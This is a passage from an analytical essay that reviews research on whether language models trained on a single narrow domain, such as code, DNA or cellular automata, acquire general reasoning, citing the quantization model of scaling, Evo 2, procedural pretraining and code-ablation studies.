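Suppose that a network needs τ examples of a unit's use in order to learn it. A corpus of D tokens contains about D·pₖ such examples, so the last unit the network can learn is the one for which D·pₙ = τ. This gives the number of units learned, n, and the loss:

n ∝ (D/τ)^(1/(α+1)) and L − E ∝ n^−α

Smooth scaling laws then arise from many small jumps. Michaud and colleagues measured α at about 0.083 for Pythia, a family of open language models. Getting ten times as far down the list would take ten times the parameters and about twelve times the data, but would reduce the loss above E by only 17%.

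The same reasoning shows what happens to a skill in a narrow corpus. Let q be the share of tokens in the domain corpus that the skill helps to predict. The network learns it only if D·q is at least τ, so it needs

D ≥ τ/q

A skill that is a thousand times rarer in code than in general text therefore takes a thousand times as many tokens to learn from code. If τ were 10,000, an illustrative figure, a model could learn skills that appear at least once every 490 million tokens from one pass through The Stack v3. With a frontier run on 41 trillion tokens of fresh code, it could learn skills that appear only once every 4 billion tokens or so. Repeating a corpus wouldn't help, because τ refers to the number of examples in the training set.

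As q approaches zero, the data needed to learn the skill grows without limit, while the loss from lacking it, which is proportional to q, approaches zero. A model could then reach the irreducible loss of its domain without learning the skill, and its scaling law would not reveal the gap. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) applies the quantization model to board games and finds that the frequency of positions in Connect Four and Pentago also follows a power law. Data from a single game can therefore have the statistics that the quantization model requires for smooth scaling.

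The model does allow for spillover, because each domain has its own order of skills and some that are common in one domain are useful in others. Code constantly requires keeping track of nested brackets and of values that change from line to line, so a code model should learn these skills early, perhaps earlier than a general model would. By this account, the scale view is right about skills the domain uses, including rare ones, and the coverage view is right about the rest, which for strict code might include judging whether a witness is lying.

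Michaud and colleagues tested the model on an artificial dataset with 500 subtasks, some much more common than others. Each subtask was to determine whether the sum of three particular bits in a 100-bit string was odd or even. The overall loss fell smoothly, while the networks learned individual subtasks abruptly, roughly from most to least common. The evidence from real text is weaker. They sorted 10,000 tokens into groups that seemed to rely on the same skill. The sizes of the groups fell off with a slope of about −1.24, with an estimated uncertainty of at least 0.2, where the model predicts −1.08. On most tokens, performance improved gradually over several model sizes instead of jumping once.

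The same scaling laws have other explanations. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* uses two properties of text, rather than units of skill, to predict how loss falls with more data: how quickly the correlation between tokens fades with distance, and how much a longer context reduces uncertainty about the next token. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) keeps the separate skills but proposes a different learning process, which it finds more in line with published scaling laws. The prediction about unused skills doesn't depend on which explanation is right, because training a network to predict tokens doesn't directly reward learning something that never improves those predictions.

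This argument assumes that skills are independent, which Michaud and colleagues list as a limitation of their model. If skills build on one another, a network trained on one domain might form a skill that the domain never uses by combining skills that it uses all the time. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites work in which language models learned component tasks before composite ones, and other work in which broad training supplied what a narrow skill required. The scale view holds in a narrow domain only if networks can combine skills in this way without any practice on the finished skill. The network failed a small test of this ability, which used the sum of a line and a wave.

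### Whether ability follows coverage

The 2026 essay *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* takes the coverage view much further. It claims that language models do well on tasks they trained on, tend to fail on novel ones, and show "no notable signs of generalization". It attributes their uneven abilities to an uneven supply of data. Coding improved quickly because GitHub records finished programs along with the revisions and discussions behind them, with over a billion commits and 500 million merged pull requests a year. Mathematics improved after developers collected better sources and generated more data, up to a trillion tokens for Qwen2.5-Math. Science lags because papers leave out most of the failed experiments and discarded designs.

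This history fits the essay's claim but can't establish it, because developers increased model size, data and computing power at the same time and collected the most data for the skills they most wanted. The essay grants that scale explains part of the gains in mathematics. All its examples are general models that received extra data in one area. They show that data about mathematics improves performance in mathematics, which is consistent with the scale view. They don't show how the same data affected other abilities, which a one-domain experiment would measure.

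The essay also makes several exceptions. It accepts that GPT-3 could learn somewhat novel tasks from a handful of examples. It leaves open whether reinforcement learning is necessary, but suggests it may be the most efficient way to unlock a new ability such as reasoning, which other models can then acquire by training on the first model's output. If so, the first model's new ability came from a training process and not from existing examples of it. A supporter of the essay's view could count the model's successful attempts during reinforcement learning as new data, but then any ability a model acquires would count as covered by its training data, and no result could contradict the view.

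Some leading advocates of scale have become more cautious too. In another interview with Patel, in November 2025, Sutskever suggested that models generalise inadequately. He thought this, together with developers designing training around the tests, might explain why models score well on tests but disappoint in use. Goedecke reports in *Overtraining as the path to human-like AI* that Gwern now has a theory of why language models lack truly flexible intelligence. Sutskever and Gwern were both talking about models with very broad training data, so a lack of breadth can't be the only problem.

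The coverage view is more credible in its weaker form, which holds that a model generalises within the families of tasks that its data represents well, and unreliably beyond them. The strong form, that models don't generalise at all, is hard to reconcile with the regression experiments, in which networks solved tasks that appeared nowhere in their training data. If the weaker form is right, training on a single domain should also help with outside tasks that need the same operations in roughly the same combinations, but with little else.

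## Models trained on DNA and other non-linguistic sequences

If the weaker coverage view is right, a model trained only on DNA should be able to do some tasks unrelated to biology. Genomes contain no English, so the model couldn't have learned those tasks from English text.

### Hidden rules written in nucleotides

The bit-string test that Breslow and colleagues gave to Evo 2 and Qwen3 has 100 rules. Thirty are basic operations, such as reversing the string, rotating it by one place, or filling it with its most common bit. The other 70 combine basic operations. Each model got eight trials for each rule and each number of examples, from 1 to 128. Each trial used new examples and a test string that was not among them, and an answer counted as correct only if all eight bits were right.

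One of the rules is "flip every bit, then set the first four to zero". It turns 01011100 into 10100011 and then into 00000011. If T stands for 0 and G for 1, the prompt contains TGTGGGTT followed by TTTTTTGG, then a letter such as C to mark the end of the example. After 128 such pairs, the largest Evo 2 answered correctly in seven trials out of eight, and Qwen3-14B did so in two.

Evo 2 may have solved this task without inferring the rule. The answer depends only on the last four letters of the input, which come directly before the answer in the prompt. Among 128 examples, seven or eight will typically have an input with the same ending, so an induction head could find one of them and copy what came next. Copying an earlier answer whole always fails for the rule "flip every bit", because every input has a different answer and the test input is new. Evo 2 still got five of eight trials right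 on that rule, while Qwen3-14B got none, so this result is better evidence that a DNA model can infer a rule.

The table gives average accuracy over all 100 rules, in percent, for six of the eight models.

| Model | Training tokens | 1 example | 16 examples | 128 examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evo 2, 1 billion parameters | 1 trillion | 13.1 | 22.0 | 30.8 |
| Evo 2, 7 billion | 2.4 trillion | 14.5 | 25.2 | 41.0 |
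| Evo 2, 40 billion | 9.3 trillion | 15.0 | 26.4 | 41.1 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 13.4 | 16.1 | 23.6 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 36 trillion | 13.5 | 18.4 | 29.4 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 36 trillion | 14.0 | 22.9 | 33.8 |

Scores with a single example are mostly luck, because about a quarter of the correct answers are all zeros or all ones and the models often guess such strings. With more examples, accuracy rises roughly with the logarithm of their number, by nearly four points per doubling for the largest Evo 2. Always answering with the most common output in the prompt does not become more accurate as examples are added, and the largest Evo 2 does significantly better than that strategy from 16 examples on.

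Evo 2's lead over Qwen3 is little evidence that it is better at in-context learning. Evo 2 trained only on long sequences of a few repeated letters, whereas Qwen3 has seen very few long runs of digits. Evo 2 also has a different architecture, which mixes attention with convolutional layers and does better than a standard transformer on long DNA sequences. When Breslow and colleagues used actual 0s and 1s to make the task more legible to Qwen3, its accuracy jumped, presumably because its training data includes plenty of bit strings. They found no encoding that was fair to both models and offer the result as an existence proof of in-context learning in Evo 2, not as a ranking.

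The two models also differ in which rules they can infer. Evo 2 did well on rules that transform the whole string, such as copying or flipping it, and worse on counting rules and shifts. On one rule that ends in a shift to the right, it scored 50% and Qwen3 scored 100%. Breslow and colleagues suggest that Evo 2 has trouble with shifts because inserting or deleting a single nucleotide displaces everything after it and can ruin a whole protein, so such changes are extremely rare in surviving genomes. If that is the cause, patterns in DNA affect which unrelated puzzles the model can solve, much as the coverage view would predict. With eight trials per rule, though, the gap between 50% and 100% is only four answers.

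Evo 2 can also learn from examples in a biological task. Breslow and colleagues gave the 7-billion-parameter version stretches of human DNA, some of which were promoters, the regions where a cell starts reading a gene. They labeled each stretch with a run of one repeated nucleotide and changed the meaning of the labels from trial to trial. Accuracy rose from 48.2% with one example, about chance, to 63.6% with 16 and 68.6% with 256. When the labels on 16 examples were shuffled, accuracy fell to 50.2%, so the model was using the labels.

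Unlike the regression networks, which trained only on prompts full of examples, Evo 2 trained on a corpus that nobody designed to contain puzzles. Breslow and colleagues treat in-context learning in the two cases as different phenomena. They know of only one earlier claim that in-context learning arose outside language without training designed to produce it. That claim concerned a vision model, and they discount it because the prompts were long sequences of consecutive frames. Evo 2 is therefore the best support the scale view has from a single natural domain, and it shows that predicting one non-linguistic kind of data can produce some ability to infer arbitrary rules.

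### From 7 billion to 40 billion parameters

The scale view also predicts that this ability should grow with model size. Accuracy with 128 examples rose from 30.8% to 41.0% between 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, but by only 0.1 percentage points between 7 billion and 40 billion. The 40-billion-parameter model also trained on nearly four times as much data as the 7-billion one, so it used about 22 times the compute by the 6ND rule. Accuracy of 41% still leaves a lot of room for improvement on the test.

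Adding parameters and genomes produced almost no improvement on this test over this range. This counts against the expectation that general rule inference will keep improving as a DNA model gets better at DNA.

These results are much weaker evidence for a ceiling. Each score has a standard error of more than three points, so the test could miss a modest gain. The larger model was 2.3 points ahead at 64 examples and 0.9 behind at 32. Evo 2 comes in only three sizes, and the smallest also had a shorter context and less data, so even the earlier jump isn't purely an effect of size. The flattening may also have little to do with DNA. Breslow and colleagues fitted the rate at which each model improves with more examples, and for Qwen3 too this rate grows much more slowly beyond about 4 billion parameters, despite its 36 trillion tokens of varied text. The test's strange format could be limiting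 both families' scores. Testing whether narrow data causes the flattening would require training a text model and a DNA model at several larger sizes and giving them a test that favours neither.

### Cellular automata before English

The bit-string test shows what a DNA model can do in its own alphabet. Other researchers have trained a network first on non-linguistic data and then on language, to test whether anything it learned from the first is useful for the second.

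Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, generated their data from grids of 12 by 12 cells, each in one of ten states. At every step, a small neural network computed each cell's next state from the current states of the cell and its eight neighbours. They set the network's weights at random for each sequence and never trained it, so each sequence followed its own arbitrary rule. They treated each two-by-two block of cells as a token and wrote successive grids one after another. They discarded sequences that an ordinary file-compression program could shrink to half their size or less, because those were too predictable.

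Lee and colleagues then trained a transformer to predict the next token in each sequence. Memorising the rule behind one sequence doesn't help with the next, so the transformer has to infer each rule from the grids earlier in that sequence. After 164 million tokens, they replaced the transformer's vocabulary-specific layers and trained it as usual on web text, mathematical text or code.

They measured the effect in perplexity, the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 14 is the uncertainty of choosing among 14 equally likely tokens. On one collection of web text, a model with 1.6 billion parameters reached 13.82 when first trained on the automata and 14.66 without them. The difference is a 5.7% reduction in perplexity, or about 2% in loss. Most of the improvements were between 4% and 6%, though the best model with 400 million parameters improved by 8.6%. The largest model, with 3 billion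 parameters, needed 1.6 times fewer tokens to match the same model trained without automata, and its advantage lasted through 98 billion tokens of text.

Starting with a little extra text instead of automata had almost no effect. Even when Lee and colleagues used 1.6 billion tokens of text in that first stage, ten times as many as the automata, and let the model keep its vocabulary layers, the model that had started with automata finished with 5% lower perplexity. This doesn't mean that automata are better training data than text, because all of these models later read billions of tokens of text in the main stage, so a little more at the start added little that was new. Lee and colleagues give a similar explanation, that text is full of repeated topics and phrases while each automaton sequence is a new function. They add that language models learn shallow local patterns first, and that text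 has many of them.

The effect on reasoning tests was smaller. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 36.6% to 37.9%, and the share solved in a single attempt rose from 3.8% to 4.4%. These models had also trained on GSM8K's practice problems before the test. On BigBench-Lite, a mixed set of reasoning tasks, the score for four attempts rose from 25.9% to 36.5%, but the score for one attempt fell from 15.4% to 15.0%. A programming test showed no significant difference. So a model can get noticeably better at predicting text while its reasoning hardly improves.

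Training on more automaton data did not always help more. With 10 or 15 cell states, the benefit peaked at an intermediate number of tokens and then levelled off, while with two states it kept growing over the range that Lee and colleagues tested. The best kind of automaton also depended on the data used in later training. Models later trained on web text gained most from the least compressible sequences, while those trained on code gained most from more regular ones. This is consistent with code being more compressible, since it compresses to about 32% of its size and the web and mathematical text to between 60% and 70%.

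### What carries over, and in which layers

A transformer consists mainly of attention layers, which bring information from earlier positions in a sequence to the current one, and MLP layers, which process the content of each position separately. After the automaton stage, Lee and colleagues reset one kind of layer at a time to random values, then trained on text or code. Resetting the attention layers removed most of the benefit. Keeping the MLP layers' values from the automaton stage hurt performance on web text and made almost no difference on code.

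This makes sense given what the automata require. To predict a block, the network has to attend to the same position in the previous grid, exactly 38 tokens earlier, and use what happened there before under similar conditions. Such comparisons between positions work the same way whether the tokens are blocks of cells or English words. The MLP layers presumably learn which blocks are common, which is useless for English. Lee and colleagues also found 22 times as many induction heads in the automaton-trained models as in randomly initialised ones. Untrained networks would be expected to contain very few such heads, so this shows that training on automata can produce them, but not that it does so better than training on text.

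However, the finding about attention is disputed for natural language. Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, ran similar experiments with procedural data, which is the output of simple algorithms such as sorting a list, removing duplicates or balancing brackets. They tested keeping only the attention layers or only the MLP layers from the first stage. The attention layers were more useful for pure code and the MLP layers for natural language, while keeping both worked best for code with comments and for mathematics written partly in words. The two groups used different data, and Jiang and colleagues mostly used smaller models, which may explain the disagreement. Jiang and colleagues find their result for language puzzling because other researchers think MLP layers store facts, and procedural data such as sorted lists contains no facts.

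They needed even less procedural data than Lee and colleagues did. With about 2 million procedural tokens, 0.3% of the main corpus, a model reached the same loss on web text using 55% of the usual data. The figure was 67% for code and 86% for mathematics, which used about 10 million procedural tokens. As with the automata, more procedural data was not always better. The improvements persisted in models with up to 1.3 billion parameters.

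The gains come from something about the structure of the data. Jiang and colleagues tested whether early training helps only by setting a network's weights to a convenient size. They shuffled the trained weights within each layer of small networks, which keeps their sizes but destroys their arrangement, and performance dropped sharply. When they shuffled the procedural sequences themselves, performance fell to the level of a network that started untrained.

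The effect of procedural training is also quite specific. In small two-layer networks, training on balanced brackets raised accuracy from about 10% to 98% on retrieving one value from a list of 30 labelled values. Training on a one-dimensional cellular automaton helped most with adding numbers written in reverse, while training on removing duplicates lowered accuracy on that addition task from 76% to 45%. Jiang and colleagues also combined skills by joining the attention layers from one network with the MLP layers from another. The combined network averaged 89% over four tasks, compared with 57% without procedural training.

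### A stack helps and a queue does not

*Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, shows how narrow these effects can be. The models, with 135 million and 360 million parameters, first trained on simulated operations on a stack, a memory in which the last item added is the first one removed. The model reads a series of additions and removals and then has to list what remains. For example, if the operations are add A, add B, remove, add C, the answer is A and C. This stage took up about 1% of the training tokens. The models then trained on web text and finally on 20,000 questions from each test.

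On MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions, the smaller model gained 3.9 points on a 100-point measure of overlap with the correct answers. The gains on two similar tests were smaller, and on one of them the larger model didn't improve. All the consistent gains were on questions where each step needs the answer to the one before, such as finding a film's director and then that person's birthplace. The models showed no clear improvement on questions that compare or merge separate facts. The stack exercise seems to have taught the models to track a changing state, and they could use that skill on English questions that required it.

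Shinnick and colleagues then replaced the stack with a queue, in which the first item added is the first one removed. The two exercises look almost the same on the page and led to a similar loss on web text. But models trained first on the queue did worse on the questions than models with no first stage. This result fits the coverage view well, but it also shows how hard it is to tell in advance what a body of data covers, since few people would have guessed that stacks prepare a model for questions about film directors and queues don't.

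The stack models' gains didn't show up in their loss on web text either. That loss was about the same as without the first stage, or slightly worse. This fits poorly with the scale view, as did the similar mismatch in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*.

### What had to follow

In all of these experiments on text, code or mathematics, the network trained on non-linguistic data first and then had ordinary training on the target domain. Training on automata gave a network reusable operations, such as matching a pattern and applying a rule, but no words. Some of the small experiments skipped language. Jiang and colleagues trained a network on brackets and then on retrieval, and Shinnick and colleagues trained one on stacks and then on following chains of links, so both networks still trained on the new task before the test. Only Evo 2 solved its new task, bit-string puzzles, with no further training,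 and those puzzles had to be written in nucleotides.

The first stage was also a small part of training, about 0.1% to 4% of the tokens, whereas a frontier run on one domain would take all its tokens from that domain. The benefit of some automata had already levelled off at a far smaller scale. Automata are also an unusual domain, since Lee and colleagues drew a new rule for every sequence, which gave far more variety of rules than a natural corpus is likely to have. Their success is partly due to this variety, so it doesn't show that genomes or GitHub would work as well.

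Lee and colleagues hope eventually to do nearly all pretraining on synthetic data, then add meaning from a small, carefully chosen body of text. A researcher could try something similar with Evo 2 by training it on a modest amount of English, training a fresh network of the same design on the same English, and giving both a reasoning test. If Evo 2 did better, the advantage would have to come from the DNA. Training on DNA before English is probably the right order, since Shinnick and colleagues found that their abstract data helped far less when they mixed it into the text, and not at all when it came after.

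## What training on code alone teaches

Source code has a better reputation than any other single domain for teaching models to reason. The reputation began with OpenAI's 2022 models, one of which, code-davinci-002, did better than text-davinci-002 on mathematics and on commonsense questions in a structured format. Uchiyama, Kojima and colleagues describe this result in *Which Programming Language and What Features at Pre-training Stage Affect Downstream Logical Inference Performance?* (2024), but add that comparisons between code and text models are often unfair because the models differ in size or amount of training data, and outsiders don't know either figure for closed models. Code still became a standard part of pretraining data, and Zhao, Fang and colleagues put its usual share for a general model at 10% to 30% in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (2026).

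Some companies have gone further and presented coding as a route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Poolside, which builds models for software development, argues in *Announcing our $500 million fundraise to make progress towards AGI* that programmers improve by running their code, seeing it fail and trying again. It believes language models need far more of this feedback, so its models attempt millions of tasks in 130,000 real code bases. Poolside also points out that compilers and tests give objective feedback on a huge variety of tasks, which lets a model keep producing new data to learn from. Data Phoenix, a news site, quotes Poolside's chief executive, Jason Warner, as saying that software development will be the first broad capability in which AI reaches and surpasses human level. Warner and his co-founder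 Eiso Kant presented the same approach in a conference talk, AI Engineer's *AGI* (2025).

Poolside describes its models as "trained on language and code", and its argument depends on feedback during reinforcement learning, a post-training step, so none of this is a claim about training on code alone. Coding could be the best way to further train an already general model even if a model trained from scratch only on code never learned to reason about anything else.

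### Code models on tests in English

*SantaCoder* (Ben Allal, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents a model trained from scratch on three programming languages. According to Uchiyama and colleagues, the model beat GPT-NeoX, an open general model, on HELM, a broad suite of language-model tests. *StarCoder* (2023) reports a similar result for a later code model, StarCoderBase, on HELM's reasoning tasks, excluding the coding ones. StarCoderBase generally did much better than the other models with public weights, and often matched or beat much larger models. The competition was fairly weak, since HELM did not yet include LLaMA, Meta's family of open models.

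*StarCoder* speculates that the mixture of code and natural language in the training data contributed to these scores. The results would be remarkable if the models had learned to reason from programs, but a HELM score can't separate the effect of code from that of natural language.

*To Code, or Not To Code?* (Aryabumi et al., 2024) provides a more direct test by varying the proportion of code in the training data, up to 100%. According to Zhao and colleagues' summary, about 25% code gave the best overall performance, and more than 75% severely harmed performance on tasks that depend on knowledge. High-quality synthetic code helped more than large quantities of code from the web.

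The best share was therefore far below 100%. This counts against training a useful general model on code alone, but it is better evidence about missing facts than about reasoning. Aryabumi and colleagues also counted Markdown, HTML and CSS as code. README files are usually written in Markdown, so even a corpus of only "code" in this sense could contain a lot of English prose.

### One programming language at a time

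To make a fair comparison, Uchiyama and colleagues trained the same small network, GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, from scratch separately on each of 13 datasets. Ten of the datasets each contained one programming language, and the other three were Wikipedia and two collections of web text, FineWeb and C4. Each network made three passes over about 200 million tokens. The researchers did not filter the datasets thoroughly, so the code contained English comments and the web text contained some code.

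They then gave the networks two logic tests that require no knowledge of the world. In Formal Logic Deduction (FLD), the prompt states some facts and a hypothesis in artificial English, and the network must answer PROVED, DISPROVED or UNKNOWN. In bAbI, the questions are simpler and the answer is a particular word. Each prompt began with three solved examples. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the networks.

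| Training data | Parameters | FLD | bAbI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia | 124 million | 14 | 1 |
| FineWeb | 124 million | 0 | 0 |
| Python | 124 million | 34 | 7 |
| C | 124 million | 34 | 6 |
| HTML | 124 million | 33 | 5 |
| Java | 124 million | 5 | 4 |
| FineWeb | 774 million | 0 | 6 |
| Python | 774 million | 32 | 7 |
| FineWeb | 1.5 billion | 0 | 4 |
| Python | 1.5 billion | 32 | 5 |

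Uchiyama and colleagues' results give little support to their conclusion that programming languages contain something that brings out logical inference. The best networks trained on code score 35% on FLD, where guessing among the three possible answers gives about 33%. Networks trained on HTML, which mostly describes the layout of web pages and has no loops or conditions, do as well as those trained on Python.

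A score of zero on a three-way question is also strange, because random guessing would be right a third of the time. The text networks scored zero because they did not answer in the required form. In one sample, the FineWeb network wrote a valid label and then kept repeating the instructions. In another, it answered with the word CONTAIN. The Python network wrote a single label and stopped. The prompts may have given the Python network an advantage, since they present the hypothesis, the facts and the answer much like variable assignments in a program, with a name, an equals sign and a value.

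*Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026) suggests how code could teach this kind of behaviour. It discusses tool calls, the structured requests that a language model sends to other software. These consist largely of braces, quotation marks, colons and short names, sequences that are among the most common in code but rare in prose. Brackets and quotation marks in code are also almost always paired, across billions of examples. A network trained mostly on code would therefore give well-formed output a high probability from the start.

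The best evidence that FLD measured knowledge of the answer format comes from a further experiment by Uchiyama and colleagues. When they fine-tuned the networks on FLD examples, the text-trained networks overtook the code-trained ones. Fine-tuning presumably taught all the networks the format, and code was then no longer the better preparation for deduction.

The bAbI scores are slightly better evidence for spillover, because a network can't score 7% on bAbI by guessing among three labels. But the gap between networks trained on Python and those trained on FineWeb fell from seven points to one in the larger GPT-2 networks. A 774-million-parameter network based on LLaMA scored zero on bAbI after training on either dataset.

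### Taking the English out

Uchiyama and colleagues also made versions of the Python data that come close to a strict corpus. Removing comments and documentation strings lowered the FLD score from 34% to 23%. When they also replaced every variable and function name with a random string, the FLD score fell to zero and the bAbI score was 1%.

With nearly all the English gone, the network scored zero on the tests, which shows that the earlier scores depended on English in the code. The zero doesn't show that the network can't reason, just as failing an English exam wouldn't show that Evo 2 can't.

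English words alone were not enough, however. In another version, the researchers kept the original names but shuffled them among the places where names occur. The programs remained grammatical but no longer made sense, and the score on FLD again fell to zero. Uchiyama and colleagues take this as a sign that the network learns meaning from the dependencies between parts of a program and can apply it to unfamiliar logic problems. They may be right, but every score here is at or below chance, so the shuffling may only have stopped the network from producing valid labels. Their comparison of simple and complex programs had a similar problem. Networks trained on deeply nested Python scored 25%, compared with 35% for those trained on shallow programs, but they often answered with long runs of blanks, probably because nested code has so much indentation.

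Researchers could question a strict code model in code instead. The prompt might list calls to an unknown function with their results, such as f([0, 1, 0]) == [1, 0, 1], and end with a call whose result is missing. The hidden rules that Breslow and colleagues gave to Evo 2 would fit this format easily. The format would also be more natural for a code model than nucleotides standing for bits are for a DNA model, since programmers often write tests like this.

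### The same network trained on stories and on programs

*Language, Not Code Abstraction* (Parra, 2026) compared code and English with better controls, though not on reasoning. Parra trained 25 copies of the smallest GPT-2, five on each of five datasets, with the same tokenizer and about 500 million tokens each. The datasets were TinyStories (short stories in simple English), Python, C functions, and the same C functions in two lower-level forms, assembly language and machine code. The Python and C source was nearly pure code. The Python files had no comments, and only about 6% of the C functions had English ones, but names and pieces of text inside the programs still made up 23% of the Python characters.

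On BLiMP, a test of picking the grammatical sentence from a pair, the story-trained network got 64% right and the code-trained networks got 53% to 55%. Guessing gives 50%. Parra also measured how well each network's internal activity, as it processed English sentences, predicted brain recordings from people reading the same sentences. The table shows the correlation on the two datasets where training on stories made a clear difference.

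| Training | Pereira-243 | Tuckute2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (random parameters) | 0.064 | 0.274 |
| Code, average of four datasets | 0.069 | 0.266 |
| TinyStories | 0.122 | 0.325 |

Code-trained networks performed about as well as untrained ones. On two further datasets, training on stories had no reliable advantage over training on code. The languages never ranked in the order Python, C, assembly, machine code, from best to worst, as they should have if abstract structure were what mattered. However, 64% of the Python files were exact duplicates, so the comparison was not entirely fair to Python.

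A network could reason well while representing sentences in a way no brain does, so a fit to brain recordings doesn't measure reasoning. The result mainly shows how little English a network picks up from nearly strict code. One of Parra's follow-up experiments is more relevant to spillover. Parra retrained only the part of each code network that represents individual tokens, using English stories, and its average score on Pereira-243 rose by 0.028. The same amount of extra training on code raised it by 0.002. Like the networks that Lee and colleagues trained on automata, the code networks may have contained something useful for English once they had the vocabulary. But an untrained network with the same new vocabulary might have improved just as much, and Parra's comparison with extra code training doesn't rule this out.

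### Removing code from a large mixture

The experiments described so far used tiny networks. Zhao and colleagues worked at a much larger scale, but code was only one part of their data. Their corpus of about 10 trillion tokens had seven parts: web text, code, mixed code and prose, mathematics, Wikipedia, books, and text in other languages. They trained mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small subnetworks and send each token to only a few of them. They probably trained the models on only a fraction of the corpus. They list 24,000 training steps of 2,048 sequences each, which would total 10 trillion tokens only if each sequence were about 200,000 tokens long.

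Zhao and colleagues defined code unusually strictly, counting only standalone functions, scripts and program segments, mostly from GitHub, without comments or explanations. Notebooks, question-and-answer pages and other documents that alternate between code and prose went into the mixed category. They then trained one model on all the data and another on the data without code, enlarging the other six parts in proportion to keep the total number of tokens the same. Both models' training data included the mixed category.

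As expected, the model without code was much worse at programming, but it was better at mathematics. On average, the model with code scored 14.38% lower in math, in relative terms, and the gap was largest on hard tests. It scored 71.53% lower on Minerva-Math, 47.16% lower on OlympiadBench and 22.64% lower on MATH, but 0.4% higher on GSM8K's school problems. It was also about 2% worse on the common-sense tests PIQA and HellaSwag.

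Zhao and colleagues repeated the comparison with four smaller models and report that the pattern held, which is true of the average score but not of every test. The scores below are percentages, and the higher score in each pair is in bold. The two dense models are ordinary transformers without experts.

| Model | Math average, with / without code | MATH500, with / without | OlympiadBench, with / without |
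| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32 experts | 36.2 / **38.5** | 26.4 / **33.6** | **10.2** / 9.3 |
| 16 experts | 31.6 / **32.9** | 24.0 / **27.0** | **14.2** / 10.8 |
| Dense, 5 billion parameters | 45.1 / **46.6** | 38.0 / **45.4** | **15.6** / 12.9 |
| Dense, 1 billion parameters | 20.1 / **25.1** | 22.8 / **25.6** | **4.2** / 0.6 |

The average loss was 3% to 6% in three of the models and 20% in the smallest. On OlympiadBench, code helped all four models, whereas the main experiment found a 47% loss. This suggests that a large percentage change on a single hard test, where the models solve few problems, is weak evidence. Overall, standalone code gave these models no general boost in mathematics and probably made them slightly worse at it.

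Zhao and colleagues ran the same experiment with mathematics. Including it raised scores by 37.11% on CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems, and by 11.26% on LiveCodeBench. It lowered scores by 17.30% on CruxEval, which tests reasoning about what a program does, and by 6.12% on MBPP, another programming test. They suggest that mathematics supplies problem-solving methods that competitive programming needs but competes with the mixed kind of reasoning that CruxEval requires.

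These results are even less stable. Training on mathematics raised the CruxEval score in all four smaller models, for instance from 21.1% to 24.8% in the 32-expert model. But it raised the CodeForces score in only one of the four and lowered it in another. The appendix also gives identical overall programming scores for the 16-expert and 32-expert models, which looks like a copying error. By comparison, training on mathematics had a large and consistent effect on math scores. Without it, the 32-expert model's average math score fell by roughly half, from 36.2% to 17.7%.

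### Whether mixed text deserves the credit

Zhao and colleagues attribute the reasoning gains in earlier work to text that combines code or mathematics with explanations, rather than to standalone code. Such text shows a problem, the steps towards a solution and the reasons for them, whereas a program on GitHub usually shows only the solution.

They tested a related idea within mathematics by training a simple classifier to tell code from ordinary web text, then using it to select mathematical passages with a similarly structured layout. The selected passages were about five times as long as those in the MATH dataset, had far more indentation, and averaged 4.4 steps of derivation instead of 3.4. Replacing part of the mathematical data with these passages, without increasing the total share of mathematics, raised the average math score by 17.56% and lowered programming scores by only about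 1%. Scores rose most on the hard tests but fell by 6.29% on GSM8K.

This shows that the way a text sets out its reasoning can matter more than the amount of text on the subject. It is weaker evidence about code, for two reasons. The selected passages were longer and more detailed as well as more structured, so the structure may not have been the cause. More importantly, both models in the code experiment were trained on the mixed code and prose, so the experiment can't show what that material contributes. Training a third model without it would have tested the explanation directly, and until that is done the explanation remains a plausible conjecture.

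### Why subtraction is not isolation

Zhao and colleagues compared a model trained on everything with a model trained on everything except code. A model trained only on code might well be bad at mathematics, but their experiment didn't test that. There are three reasons why the effect of removing code can differ from what a model learns from code alone.

One complication is that the token budget is fixed, so removing code means adding more of the other data. Suppose that code makes up 20% of a mixture and mathematics 10%. Removing the code and scaling up the rest proportionally raises mathematics to 12.5%, a quarter more than before. Some of the improvement in mathematics would then come from the extra mathematics data. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their results as the effect of substituting one kind of data for another.

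Removing a domain from the training data can also make it look useless when it is only redundant. Under the quantization model, if web text and code both contain enough examples of a skill, such as following a chain of conditions, a network will learn it with or without the code. Removing the code will then seem to have no effect, even though a network trained on code alone might also have learned the skill.

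Finally, code might help only when combined with other text. A network could learn from programs how to keep track of changing values but need English to apply this to a word problem. Adding code to a mixture would then improve reasoning in English, even though a model trained on code alone would lack that ability. An experiment with mixtures, whatever its size, can therefore overstate or understate what code alone teaches.

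### What different papers mean by code

Ma, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?*, reached a more favourable conclusion than Zhao and colleagues. They compared two models with 2.6 billion parameters each. The first had been trained on 100 gigabytes of mostly Chinese text. They trained the second from scratch on a similar 100 gigabytes plus 50 gigabytes of Python, and found that the mixture significantly improved general reasoning.

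| Test | Text only | Text and code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logic | 36.36 | 40.90 |
| Legal questions | 27.00 | 28.70 |
| Science questions | 45.93 | 46.06 |
| Analogies | 32.24 | 36.12 |
| Matching code to questions | 47.01 | 50.50 |

The gains outside programming are small. The logic score rose by one question, from 8 to 9 correct out of 22. The science score hardly moved, so the analogies are the main evidence. But the second model also had 50% more data by size and a vocabulary about three times as large, so the gain on analogies may not be due to code alone. Ma and colleagues added code to the text, while Zhao and colleagues replaced other data with code. Both results could be right if a model gains a little from extra code but would gain more from the same amount of extra text.

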